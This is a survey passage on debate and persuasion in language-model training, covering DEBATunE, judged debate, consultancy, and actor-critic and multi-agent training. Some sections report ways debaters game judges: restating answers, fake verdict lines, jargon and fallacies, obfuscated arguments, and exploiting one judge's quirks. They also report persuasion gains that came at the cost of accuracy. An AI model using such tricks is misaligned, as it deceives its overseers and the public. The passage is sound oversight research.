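*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion by asking 76,977 adults in Britain to rate their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In one experiment, SFT on highly persuasive conversations increased the persuasive effect of two Llama models by only 0.26 percentage points, which could be chance. Generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one that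 a reward model predicted would be most persuasive added 2.32 points.

This is a reason to doubt that DEBATunE makes a model more persuasive, since it also relies on SFT and its training texts were never required to persuade anyone. The comparison is indirect, because DEBATunE trains a model to write single statements and to imitate a different kind of text. Still, a higher quality score from GPT-4 can't replace measuring whether people change their opinions.

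Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Prompting models for facts and evidence made them most persuasive, so people seem to respond to a large supply of apparent facts, including false ones. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, persuasiveness favoured the correct side, but the judge could see which quotations were genuine, whereas readers of DEBATunE statements have no such help.

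### Speaking for minorities or for anyone

Li and colleagues argue that a model which always returns to the middle is not neutral, because it gives the majority's view, or its developers' view, to people who asked for help with their own. They argue that minorities have as much right to that help and may need it more. Results for existing models give this argument some support. Zephyr kept to its assigned side in 94% of responses when that side was positive but only 73% when it was negative, so it served users on the negative side less well. DEBATunE almost removed the difference. Its training data also favours neither side, and a user who wants to understand an unfamiliar position can ask for the best case for it.

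The evidence that it represents minorities is weaker. A negative stance isn't necessarily a minority view, and GPT-3.5 wrote all the arguments, not people who hold the views. A statement can oppose organ donation throughout and still leave out what religious objectors care about. Li and colleagues suggest that statements written by people would be better training data.

However, a model trained to argue any side may argue a false or harmful one just as readily. Even if the training data is balanced, a campaign can request the same side thousands of times. The controllability measure also penalizes some honest writing, because a sentence that concedes a valid objection lowers the share of the text on the assigned side. Li and colleagues propose using safety-trained debaters and filtering their statements, but a filter for toxic content would miss a politely worded falsehood.

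Training a model to argue an assigned side also takes little data and computing power. DEBATunE needed fewer than 4,000 examples from an old model, and InspireDebate trained its models in about two to three hours on two graphics cards. Hackenburg and colleagues made an eight-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by selecting its replies, so a campaign might combine reply selection with fine-tuning on debates.

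Neither paper shows that this harm has occurred. Vicuna and WizardLM scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA after training on DEBATunE's data, so learning to argue both sides did not make them repeat more falsehoods when nobody had assigned a side. But these scores are weak evidence about what the models write when a user does assign one. In that case, much depends on whether readers know they are reading advocacy. A court knows which side a lawyer represents, but someone who finds a DEBATunE statement online doesn't see the prompt that assigned the side.

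## Training debaters to win before a judge

DEBATunE learns from closing statements that nobody judges. Other researchers kept the assigned sides but rewarded the speeches that swayed a judge. This trains a model to persuade, which seems an odd way to make it truthful. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the idea sounds similar to training for deception, but they hoped that a debater with an able opponent would win most easily by arguing for the truth.

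### Why winning might favour the truth

This hope depends on three assumptions: that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, that the opponent exposes the false ones, and that the judge can tell when this has happened. Any of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

True claims may be easier to defend because they already fit the surrounding facts. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game about a photograph that two players can see and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat, and Bob has to say it shows a dog. Alice points to a small, thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob replies that the dog is playing in grass and that the green is one of the blades. But a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green, so Bob needs another lie to explain why neither is. Each player may reveal one pixel to the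 judge, and Alice can save hers until Bob has no plausible story left.

Their experiment with handwritten digits gives a rough measure of this advantage. The judge, a small neural network, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

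Some true claims are also hard to defend, such as a conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence, which an opponent can attack one at a time. And a debater that would have given the false answer anyway doesn't have to make up an argument for it. Carro and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on debaters' beliefs that such a debater could argue for a falsehood as effectively as its opponent argues for the truth.

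To expose a false claim, the opponent has to find the flaw and explain it briefly. Even skilled people often fail at this. In the human debates studied in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 46% of the judges' mistakes came in debates where the debater on the correct side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters would miss less, but they might also build false arguments that are harder to refute. Researchers use the term "obfuscated arguments" for long chains of reasoning that the honest debater can't answer with a short, simple rebuttal.

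An opponent also adds little if it is no better than the judge at evaluating answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates about code and logic puzzles in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Finally, the judge has to respond to the exposed flaw rather than to how a debater writes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and choose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average,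 whether that side was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect. The study used only tricks that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training against a judge also selects for whatever sways the judge, so these tricks are arguably the relevant ones.

If both debaters are copies of one model, they will learn the same tricks, such as padding and jargon, and their effects on the verdict may roughly cancel out. The judge would still have to find the evidence among more padding and jargon, and the model would keep using them after training.

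The choice of judge also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about science and technology. People chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Another group read a single adviser instead of a debate, and accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, and chance could explain the difference between the two final accuracies.

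Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges, even without any added instructions about what to believe. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. Training a debater takes thousands of verdicts, so researchers nearly always use a model as the judge. These results suggest that they need to test the particular judge before they train anything against it.

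### Consultancy, or persuasion without an opponent

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether having an opponent helps. Consultancy is a one-sided format that Khan and colleagues took from Michael and colleagues, in which a coin flip determines whether the consultant argues for the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In both, one person assesses the claims of one expert who may be unreliable. If the person can't tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains the model to sound truthful. In consultancy, a coin flip makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, more often than a real assistant would, so that a judge who simply believes the consultant scores 50%, the same as a judge who guesses.

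Their experiment hid a science-fiction story from the judge, as Khan and colleagues later did, and took its questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters and consultants were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge decided when to stop, and received the score

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge had asked for another round. A judge who stops at 80% after two extra rounds scores $-0.32 - 0.10 = -0.42$ if that answer is correct. A third extra round would be worth its cost only if it raised the 80% to about 83%.

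Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. About half of the errors in consultancy came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, there was no difference between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that having an opponent made no difference because GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at either deceiving or arguing.

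As in the weak-to-strong experiment, consultancy presents only one side, so the gap between 84% and 74% combines the value of hearing both sides with the value of letting them respond to each other.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports the first of these training experiments on language models, which used versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judge. The questions again came from QuALITY, cut down to two answers each, with 1,586 for training and 500 for testing. The judge again couldn't see the passage and was told to trust only quotations that a program had verified.

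Each debater gave a single speech without seeing the other's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The debaters could try to anticipate objections, but neither could respond to what the other had argued, so the experiment hardly tested whether an opponent exposes false claims.

The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the judge's logits for the two answers, the rewards are

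$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_B = \ell_B - \ell_A.$$

The two speeches' rewards always add up to zero. If the judge considers answer A four times as likely as B, the speech for A earns $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and the speech for B earns $-1.39$. The debater learned from both speeches through PPO. At first the reward also included a score from a preference model, but later runs gave similar results without it.

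In the fuller version of the experiment, the judge trained alongside the debaters, with the correct answers as targets. The table compares its accuracy on the test questions with that of a "blind" judge that trained on the same questions but never read the speeches.

| Training step | Judge with speeches | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 67.2 |
| 25 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 67.0 |

The blind judge's accuracy is surprisingly high for a choice between two answers about a story it wasn't shown. Most of Michael and colleagues' human judges began close to 50%. Claude 2 may have seen some of the stories in pretraining, or guessed from the wording of the answers. The speeches added only about 6 points to its accuracy at the start and 11 at the end.

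The debaters became more persuasive, and picking the best of several speeches made them more so. But when Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strengths before the same judge, stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. The rise in accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% came from successive versions of the judge, which had been learning from the correct answers. This is evidence that a judge can learn to evaluate debates better, but not that training debaters to win makes verdicts more accurate. Accuracy also fell sharply when the stronger debater argued the wrong side, though less for the trained judge than for the original.

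### Self-play with a fixed judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge's weights fixed while training the debaters, so any change in accuracy had to come from the debaters. They also used QuALITY questions with a hidden story. The two debaters gave their opening speeches simultaneously, then each gave a second speech in which it could respond to the other's opening.

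The debater was a version of Llama3-8B that GradientAI had extended to read up to 262,000 tokens, since the stories run to over 10,000 tokens. The first stage of training was SFT on 2,574 speeches. Of these, 564 came from Michael and colleagues' human debates and the rest from GPT-4-Turbo's debates in Khan and colleagues' experiment. About 1,700 ordinary instruction-following examples kept the model from losing its other abilities.

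GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though they were right only half the time. It was also easy to fool. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), a preliminary report, describes adding a sentence to the start and end of the wrong side's speech that restated its answer. This raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. Ending a speech with a line that named the speaker as the winner, in the format of the judge's own verdict, did the same.

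The researchers therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judges' verdicts and stated confidence. In the preliminary work, this raised its accuracy from 69% to 74% and removed the effect of both tricks. They did not correct the human verdicts, roughly 10% of which were wrong, so the reward never depended on the correct answers, whereas the training of Anthropic's judge did. Reinforcement learning or DPO could still have found other tricks.

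### Turning verdicts into preference pairs

The second stage used a form of DPO adapted to debates. To collect pairs, the model debated itself, and in each debate one side wrote two versions of every speech:

1. The chosen side writes two opening speeches, and the opponent writes one.
2. This makes two versions of the debate. In each, the chosen side again writes two speeches and the opponent one.
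3. The judge reads the four finished debates and gives its confidence in the chosen side for each.
4. A closing speech receives the confidence from its own debate. An opening speech receives the average from the two debates that contain it.

Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that begin with the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that begin with the second. The openings' scores are the averages, 0.7 and 0.4. The pair of openings and the two pairs of closing speeches make three preference pairs.

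Standard DPO records only which speech in a pair is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by turning the scores $r_0$ and $r_1$ into a target probability,

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_0 - r_1)\big),$$

with $\gamma = 7$. For the two openings, $P = \sigma(2.1) \approx 0.89$. The first pair of closing speeches, at 0.8 and 0.6, has a smaller difference and a target of $\sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$. The loss is then

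$$\mathcal{L} = -P\log P_\theta - (1-P)\log(1-P_\theta),$$

where $P_\theta = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_0) - \log\rho(y_1)]\big)$ is the same quantity that appears in ordinary DPO. If $P$ were always 1, this would be the ordinary DPO loss. A small SFT term also encourages the model to make the better speech more likely in absolute terms, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee.

Each of the two training iterations added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, covering both sides of every question. In a test after one iteration, the version that used the size of the difference beat both the SFT model and a model trained with standard DPO.

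### What training changed

Arnesen and colleagues tested the debaters on 433 new questions. In a tournament between versions from different points in training, the SFT model won 31% of its debates and the final model won 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the final model debated each other than when two copies of the SFT model did. This effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

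Consultants were trained in the same way as the debaters. The judge sided with the SFT consultant 36% of the time and with the final consultant about 50% of the time, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. The consultants had become more persuasive without becoming more informative.

Two stronger baselines are meant to separate the advantages of debate from those of simply hearing two cases. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the two results are averaged. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The table gives the judge's accuracy over all stages of training. "Easier" questions are the 66% for which the SFT debater chose the correct answer when it could pick a side.

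| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Double consultancy | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Debate is 9 points ahead of single consultancy, but 7 of those points appear without any interaction between the two sides. Assessing a case for each answer adds 4 points, and reading the cases together adds another 3. Only the remaining 2 points depend on having an opponent, either in training or in the debate itself. This last advantage is 3.7 points on the harder questions and 0.3 on the easier ones.

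Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The transcripts contain passages that look like refutation, but the judge was just as accurate after one speech per side as after two. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on the opponent's replies to make lying difficult.

Training against an opponent may still have improved the speeches. In one-speech debates, the judge reads the same kind of transcript as in double consultancy, so the only difference is how the models trained. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with the debaters than with the consultants, although the difference from the last consultant was not statistically significant. In samarnesen's earlier one-speech experiment with other models, the two formats had performed equally well, so there is still little evidence for this benefit.

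The clearest change was in the use of quotations. The final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the SFT debater's. Training reduced the consultants' quoted words by about 70%, though this figure varied a lot, and 98% of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. A consultant's judge reads only one case and can't compare its evidence with the other side's, so the consultant loses less by repeating itself.

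The debaters' methods also worked on a different judge. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models, and the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit the quirks of one judge.

Debaters who quote more show the judge more of the hidden story. This is a simpler explanation for the 4-point gain than the hoped-for one, that competition rewards useful behaviour, though the results fit both. If it accounts for most of the gain, the training taught the debaters to pass on information, and the result may not carry over to questions where the judge has all the information and still can't work out the answer.

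### The limits of assigned sides and hidden text

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since Claude 2 and Llama3-8B are far weaker than current models. Their designs also leave questions that repeating the experiments with stronger models wouldn't settle.

In both, the researchers assigned the sides, so half of the training rewarded better arguments for a wrong answer. Both speeches in a DPO pair defend the same answer, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. In the bakery example, suppose a debater must defend 42, and the judge gives one of its speeches 0.3 and the other 0.1. Both have lost, because the answer is 36. The difference is still 0.2, so the target is again 0.80, as it would be for two speeches defending 36 with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The training never compares a speech for 36 with a speech for 42, so it can't teach the model to prefer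 the true answer, no matter how reliably the true answer wins.

In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both could choose the same one, so neither had to lie. But in their own experiments they assigned one player to lie, because if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model that learned to play well would become honest. Assigning sides is therefore a sensible way to test the rules of the game, but it can't teach a model which side to take.

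Hiding the text from the judge also stands in for a gap in ability. Irving and colleagues suggested it as a way to imitate debaters that reason better than the judge. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, however, the judge was probably the more capable model, since GPT-4-Turbo was judging an eight-billion-parameter Llama. It could have understood the story but wasn't shown it. A checked quotation can settle a dispute about a story, but nothing equivalent can settle a dispute about a subtle step in a proof, which the judge may fail to follow even when it can see the whole proof.

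Later experiments suggest that this difference matters. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. When Elasky and colleagues showed the judge everything, replies after the critic's opening statement neither helped nor harmed. However, a follow-up by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics when stronger models debated before weaker ones, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

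The last gap is between making the judge more accurate and making the model more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues measured whether the judge reached the right answer after reading a debate. A more accurate judge is useful to someone who can run a debate and consult a judge every time, but a developer usually wants a model that answers correctly by itself. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a co-author of the study made the same distinction and said that higher accuracy for the supervisor was still quite far from the goal.

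When the SFT debater could choose a side, it picked the correct answer 66% of the time, as shown in the table. The paper uses this figure only to sort questions by difficulty and gives no equivalent for the fully trained debater, so we can't tell whether training changed the model's own accuracy. Samarnesen had said that testing which side a debater chooses would interest researchers who want debate to make models more truthful. The test would have taken little extra work, though there was little reason to expect accuracy to rise, because the sides were assigned throughout training. The 2026 experiments in which a model chooses and defends its own answer make that choice part of training.

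## Training an answering model and a critic as a team

In the third use of debate in post-training, the models share the goal of reaching the right answer through discussion, whereas debaters trained before a judge are rewarded for winning. Unlike in DebateGPT, the models still hold this discussion after training, so answering each user's question takes several model calls. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the team does better than one well-trained model would.

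### The actor and the critic

ACC-Collab, the method of Estornell and colleagues, trains two models. The actor answers the question and the critic comments on the answer. In each later round, the actor reads the question, its own last reply and the critic's feedback, then writes a new reply, and the critic responds to that. The actor's reply in the last round, $z_a^{(T)}$, gives the team's answer. Training looks for the weights of the actor, $\theta_a$, and of the critic, $\theta_c$, that make this answer correct as often as possible:

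$$\max_{\theta_a}\,\max_{\theta_c}\; \Pr\big[\zeta(z_a^{(T)}) = y\big],$$

where $y$ is the known correct answer and $\zeta$ extracts the final answer from the text. The critic earns nothing for a fair or well-written comment as such. It does well when the actor ends up right.

The best strategies for the critic and the actor depend on each other, so Estornell and colleagues train the two in turn. They first hold the actor's weights fixed and train the critic to help it, then hold the new critic fixed and train the actor to respond to it. One pass gives ACC-Collab, and a second gives ACC-Collab+.

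### What a single message is worth

The known answer shows whether a whole discussion succeeded, but a discussion of five rounds contains ten messages, and a helpful one can be followed by a blunder. To train on single messages, Estornell and colleagues define the value of a message $z$ as the chance that the discussion ends correctly from there:

$$r(z) = \Pr\big[\zeta(z_a^{(T)}) = y \mid x, z\big].$$

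They estimate this by running one more round from $z$ several times and taking the share of correct answers. Stopping after one round saves computation, but the estimate misses the benefit of a remark that only helps two rounds later.

DPO also needs a better and a worse message for the same point in the discussion. Sampling many replies would eventually produce both, but a weak model may hardly ever write a good reply to a hard question. The researchers get around this by having the model write three replies at each point. The natural reply, $z$, uses the ordinary prompt. For a second reply, $z_{+}$, the prompt names the correct answer and tells the model to support it. For the third, $z_{-}$, the prompt names a wrong answer. A threshold $\varepsilon$ then determines which pair to keep:

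- If $r(z_{+}) - r(z) \ge \varepsilon$, the guided reply $z_{+}$ is preferred and the natural one rejected.
- Otherwise, if $r(z) - r(z_{-}) \ge \varepsilon$, the natural reply is preferred and the misguided one, $z_{-}$, rejected.
- If neither difference reaches $\varepsilon$, the example is thrown out.

Suppose the actor has answered 42 in the bakery example, where the right answer is 36, and the critic is being trained with a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. In its natural reply, the critic praises the clear working. The actor reaches 36 in four of ten simulated next rounds, so this reply scores 0.4. The reply guided towards 36 is a question about what happened to the burnt rolls, and it scores 0.7. The difference of 0.3 exceeds the threshold, so DPO trains the critic to prefer the question to the praise. If the reply guided towards 42 scored 0.1, it would also differ from the natural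 reply by 0.3, but the algorithm would still store only the first pair. It would store neither pair if the threshold were 0.35.

The prompt in the DPO loss leaves out the target answer, so the critic learns to write, without help, a reply that it originally wrote knowing that answer. As in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the loss also includes an SFT term.

Scores based on few simulations are noisy. If each score came from ten simulations and two replies both had a true value of 0.5, the first would score at least 0.2 above the second about 25% of the time. A higher threshold removes more of the pairs that differ only by chance, but it also discards real improvements.

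### What the trained teams gained

Estornell and colleagues tested teams built from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on five benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), MMLU, SciQ and ARC. They compared ACC-Collab with baselines including untrained debate, ordinary SFT, DebateGPT and DEBATunE. After one pass of training, ACC-Collab beat the best baseline in 13 of 15 model-benchmark combinations, though some margins were a fraction of a point. The clearest gain was for Llama on BoolQ, where accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 81.5% for DebateGPT and 81.1% for untrained debate. Average accuracy with DEBATunE was within about a point of untrained debate.

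They also paired each trained model with an untrained partner. The table gives the average accuracy over the five benchmarks after five rounds.

| Team | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained debate | 75.1 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| DebateGPT | 76.6 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Trained critic, untrained actor | 76.9 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| Trained actor, untrained critic | 78.7 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
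| Both trained, one pass | 79.1 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| Both trained, two passes | 79.4 | 78.5 | 72.7 |

When the actor was already trained, replacing the untrained critic with a trained one raised scores by 0.5 points for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral, and lowered them by 0.2 for Gemma. On BoolQ, the trained actor was ahead of the other methods in the first round, before any feedback. Much of the apparent improvement in teamwork therefore comes from a better actor. The accuracy tables also omit a team with an untrained actor and an untrained critic. Untrained debate is only a rough substitute because it uses a different format.

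The worst result was Gemma's on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 57.8% in untrained debate to 51.0%. Training only the critic left it at 56.6%, so most of the drop came from training the actor. A second pass improved Mistral's accuracy on every benchmark, by as much as 8.2 points on BBH, but lowered accuracy in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Estornell and colleagues use a separate set of questions to decide when to stop.

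The paper includes nine wrong answers, each with feedback from a critic before and after training. The untrained critic called all nine correct or mostly correct. The trained one argued for a different answer in seven cases and defended the mistake in the other two. Its arguments were not always good. In a puzzle about when a man could have visited a construction site, it argued for option D while claiming that D wasn't among the options. All nine examples start from a wrong answer, so they don't show how often the trained critic argues against a right one.

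To check the reasoning more broadly, Estornell and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the steps in discussions that had ended correctly. After one pass, grades rose in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest rise was for Mistral on BBH, from 53.8% to 81.8%, while Llama's grade on the same benchmark fell from 61.0% to 57.5%.

A critic can also raise the team's accuracy by solving the question itself and telling the actor what to write. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* for short tasks that a model can solve in one step without tools. ACC-Collab's benchmarks consist of such tasks, and its trained critics often recommend a specific option. A developer could get a second opinion without training a critic, by asking the actor twice. The fairest control would have been an actor trained on pairs of its own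 solutions and given the same number of attempts at test time.

### Later ways of crediting a message

Working out how much each message contributed is a case of credit assignment, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. There is still little research on this problem for teams of language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers, and six of them concern multiple agents.

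*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3, the most thorough version of the approach in ACC-Collab. C3 goes back to one point in a discussion, has the model write several alternative messages there, and continues the discussion to its end from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. Suppose four critiques of the answer 42 lead to success rates of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The first critique gets a credit of +0.4 because the other three average 0.3. The last gets −0.4 because the other three average 0.5, and the middle two get zero. The model writes all the alternatives without being shown the correct answer.

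This works for discussions because a text record contains everything that the later speakers will read, so a discussion can restart from any line. Chen and colleagues checked the estimates against a reference that used 16 fresh continuations per message. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A network trained to predict the values from the same data reached 0.29.

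Another approach deletes a message and measures how much worse the team does without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses counterfactual credit to stop free-riding, where one model receives the team's reward while its partner does the work. Chen and colleagues object that deletion measures the value of having any message at that point. In the bakery case, deletion would compare the question about burnt rolls with silence, but training requires comparing it with the other things the critic might have said.

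Chen and colleagues then trained a two-model team, one to write a plan and one to carry it out, using C3 and two other methods of assigning credit. One of these, MAGRPO, gives every message in a discussion the same score. C3 reached 82.8% on 500 MATH problems and MAGRPO reached 74.5%. However, this test limited each reply to 512 tokens, and MACA's results showed how much a tight limit can exaggerate a gain. In a second experiment with a 2,048-token limit, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points over four benchmarks, while MAPPO, which relies on a learned value network, improved on it by 1.2. That experiment used only one training run per method.

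C3 becomes less useful in long chains. When Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and ranked the opening messages with each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 for two agents and 0.01 for ten. In the ten-agent chain, the choice of opening message made so little difference to the final answer that there was almost no basis for ranking.

### Training the models together or one at a time

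ACC-Collab trains one model at a time, while *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains several at once by reinforcement learning. The models first answer separately, then discuss their answers. A verifier, which is a model that estimates whether an answer is correct, scores the final result. That score is the reward, and training adjusts every model's weights to increase it.

When models share a score, one can get a high score by copying a better partner. Park and colleagues therefore add incentives for corrective contributions, which repair a mistake, and persuasive ones, which influence the other models. An incentive to persuade is risky on its own because wrong answers can also be persuasive. It helps the team only to the extent that the verifier can identify correct answers.

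Park and colleagues argue that training a single model does not produce good collaboration. A constructed example shows how that could happen. Two models succeed 60% of the time when the first simply states its answer. If the first explains its working and the second reads it, they succeed 80% of the time. If the second ignores the explanation, success falls to 55%, because the explanation used up space. When the second model reads explanations with probability $p$, explaining succeeds at a rate of

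$$0.55 + 0.25\,p,$$

which is better than 0.6 only if $p$ is above 0.2. Suppose the partner reads just 10% of explanations and its weights are fixed. Training the first model alone would then teach it to stop explaining. If both models train, the second gains by reading more, and explaining can start to pay. It might not happen in time, though, since the first model may give up explaining before the second has learned to read.

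Park and colleagues report that their experiments support this conclusion. The gains from joint training, measured against the same models before training, extended to subjects outside the training data. This is useful evidence that models can learn something general about discussion, but a comparison with untrained models can't show that they had to learn it at the same time.

*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a team with three larger models whose weights were fixed, and rewarded it for the correctness of the team's answer. Across three ways of collaborating and eight tasks, this produced the best teammate in 21 of 24 settings and raised the team's results by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average. The team never did worse than before training. Rewarding the model for its own answers instead sometimes made the team worse, even when the model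 itself had improved.

In principle, the reward should be the team's score minus what the partners would have scored without the model. Feng and colleagues point out that this subtraction is unnecessary with a method like GRPO. The partners' score without the model is the same for every attempt at a given question, so it cancels out when the method subtracts the group average.

Polezhaev and colleagues compared the options more directly. Their method, Caddie, trains a critic that an agent can consult during a multi-step task, while the agent's weights stay fixed. The critic writes 16 pieces of advice at one point in the task, the agent continues from each, and the final results serve as rewards. Both models start as Qwen3-4B, and the task is MuSiQue, where the agent must combine facts from several passages.

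| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None, no critic | 21.6 |
| None, with a critic | 23.3 |
| Critic only | 46.9 |
| Agent only, no critic | 49.7 |
| Agent first, then critic | 63.6 |

Training either model roughly doubled the success rate, and training them one after the other raised it further. Polezhaev and colleagues had trained the agent until it stopped improving, so the last 13.9 points are hard to attribute to undertraining of the agent. The critic contributed much more here than in ACC-Collab, probably because an agent can go wrong partway through a long search and advice can correct it, while a critic of a one-step answer can offer little besides another answer.

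The critic also helped models it had never trained with. It raised the much larger Kimi K3's score from 38.6% to 51.0% when the passages were supplied, though gains were smaller and less consistent when the agents had to search Wikipedia. This transfer suggests that the critic learned more than how to adapt to one partner's habits.

*Critique-RL* (2025) gives similar evidence from mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B, training a critic for a fixed actor led to a MATH score 8.6 points higher than reinforcement learning on the actor alone. However, the actor-critic pair also uses more computation when answering, because it writes a critique and a revision for every problem.

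Joint training can even lower accuracy. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a main agent sends subagents to search the web and report back. Accuracy fell below its starting level when reinforcement learning gave both roles the same team reward, and also when it trained only the main agent. When the subagents' rewards depended on whether their reports were useful, joint training reached 73.5% accuracy, against 71.0% with the shared reward. Together, these experiments suggest that the choice of reward matters more than whether the models train simultaneously. The example of the unread explanations may still apply to small models that start out ignoring each other.

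### Separate models to keep answers diverse

A model that repeatedly trains on its own output tends to settle on a narrow range of solutions, which leaves identical copies of it with little to debate. *Multiagent Finetuning*, by Subramaniam and colleagues, addresses this problem by giving each debater its own weights and training data.

There are three generators, which write the first answers, and three critics, which take over in the second round. These critics differ from the one in ACC-Collab. Each reads a summary of the other answers and writes a new answer of its own, and the majority of these becomes the result. All six start as copies of one model. After a set of debates, SFT uses the majority answer to sort the data:

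- Each generator trains on its own first answers that match the final majority.
- Each critic trains on its own debates that end with the majority answer. Some of these began with a different answer, so the critic sees successful corrections. The rest had the majority answer throughout, so it also sees when to stand firm. A weight $w$ sets the mix.

In the first bakery debate, A starts with 36, B moves from 42 to 36, and C stays at 42. Generator A learns from its first answer. Critic A gets an example of keeping an answer, and critic B gets an example of correcting one. C's models get no training data from this debate. Over many questions, the three sets of data become more different.

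The experiments used 500 unlabelled training questions per dataset. The next table shows accuracy on the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels after one round of training. In the second column, all debaters are copies of one model trained on the majority's answers.

| Model | Untrained debate | One trained model | Separate generators, no critics | Generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
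| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |

The full method beat the single trained model in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, although standard errors are around two points, so individual gaps mean little. The critics seem responsible for the improvement, because without them, separate generators did slightly worse than one trained model after one round for all four base models.

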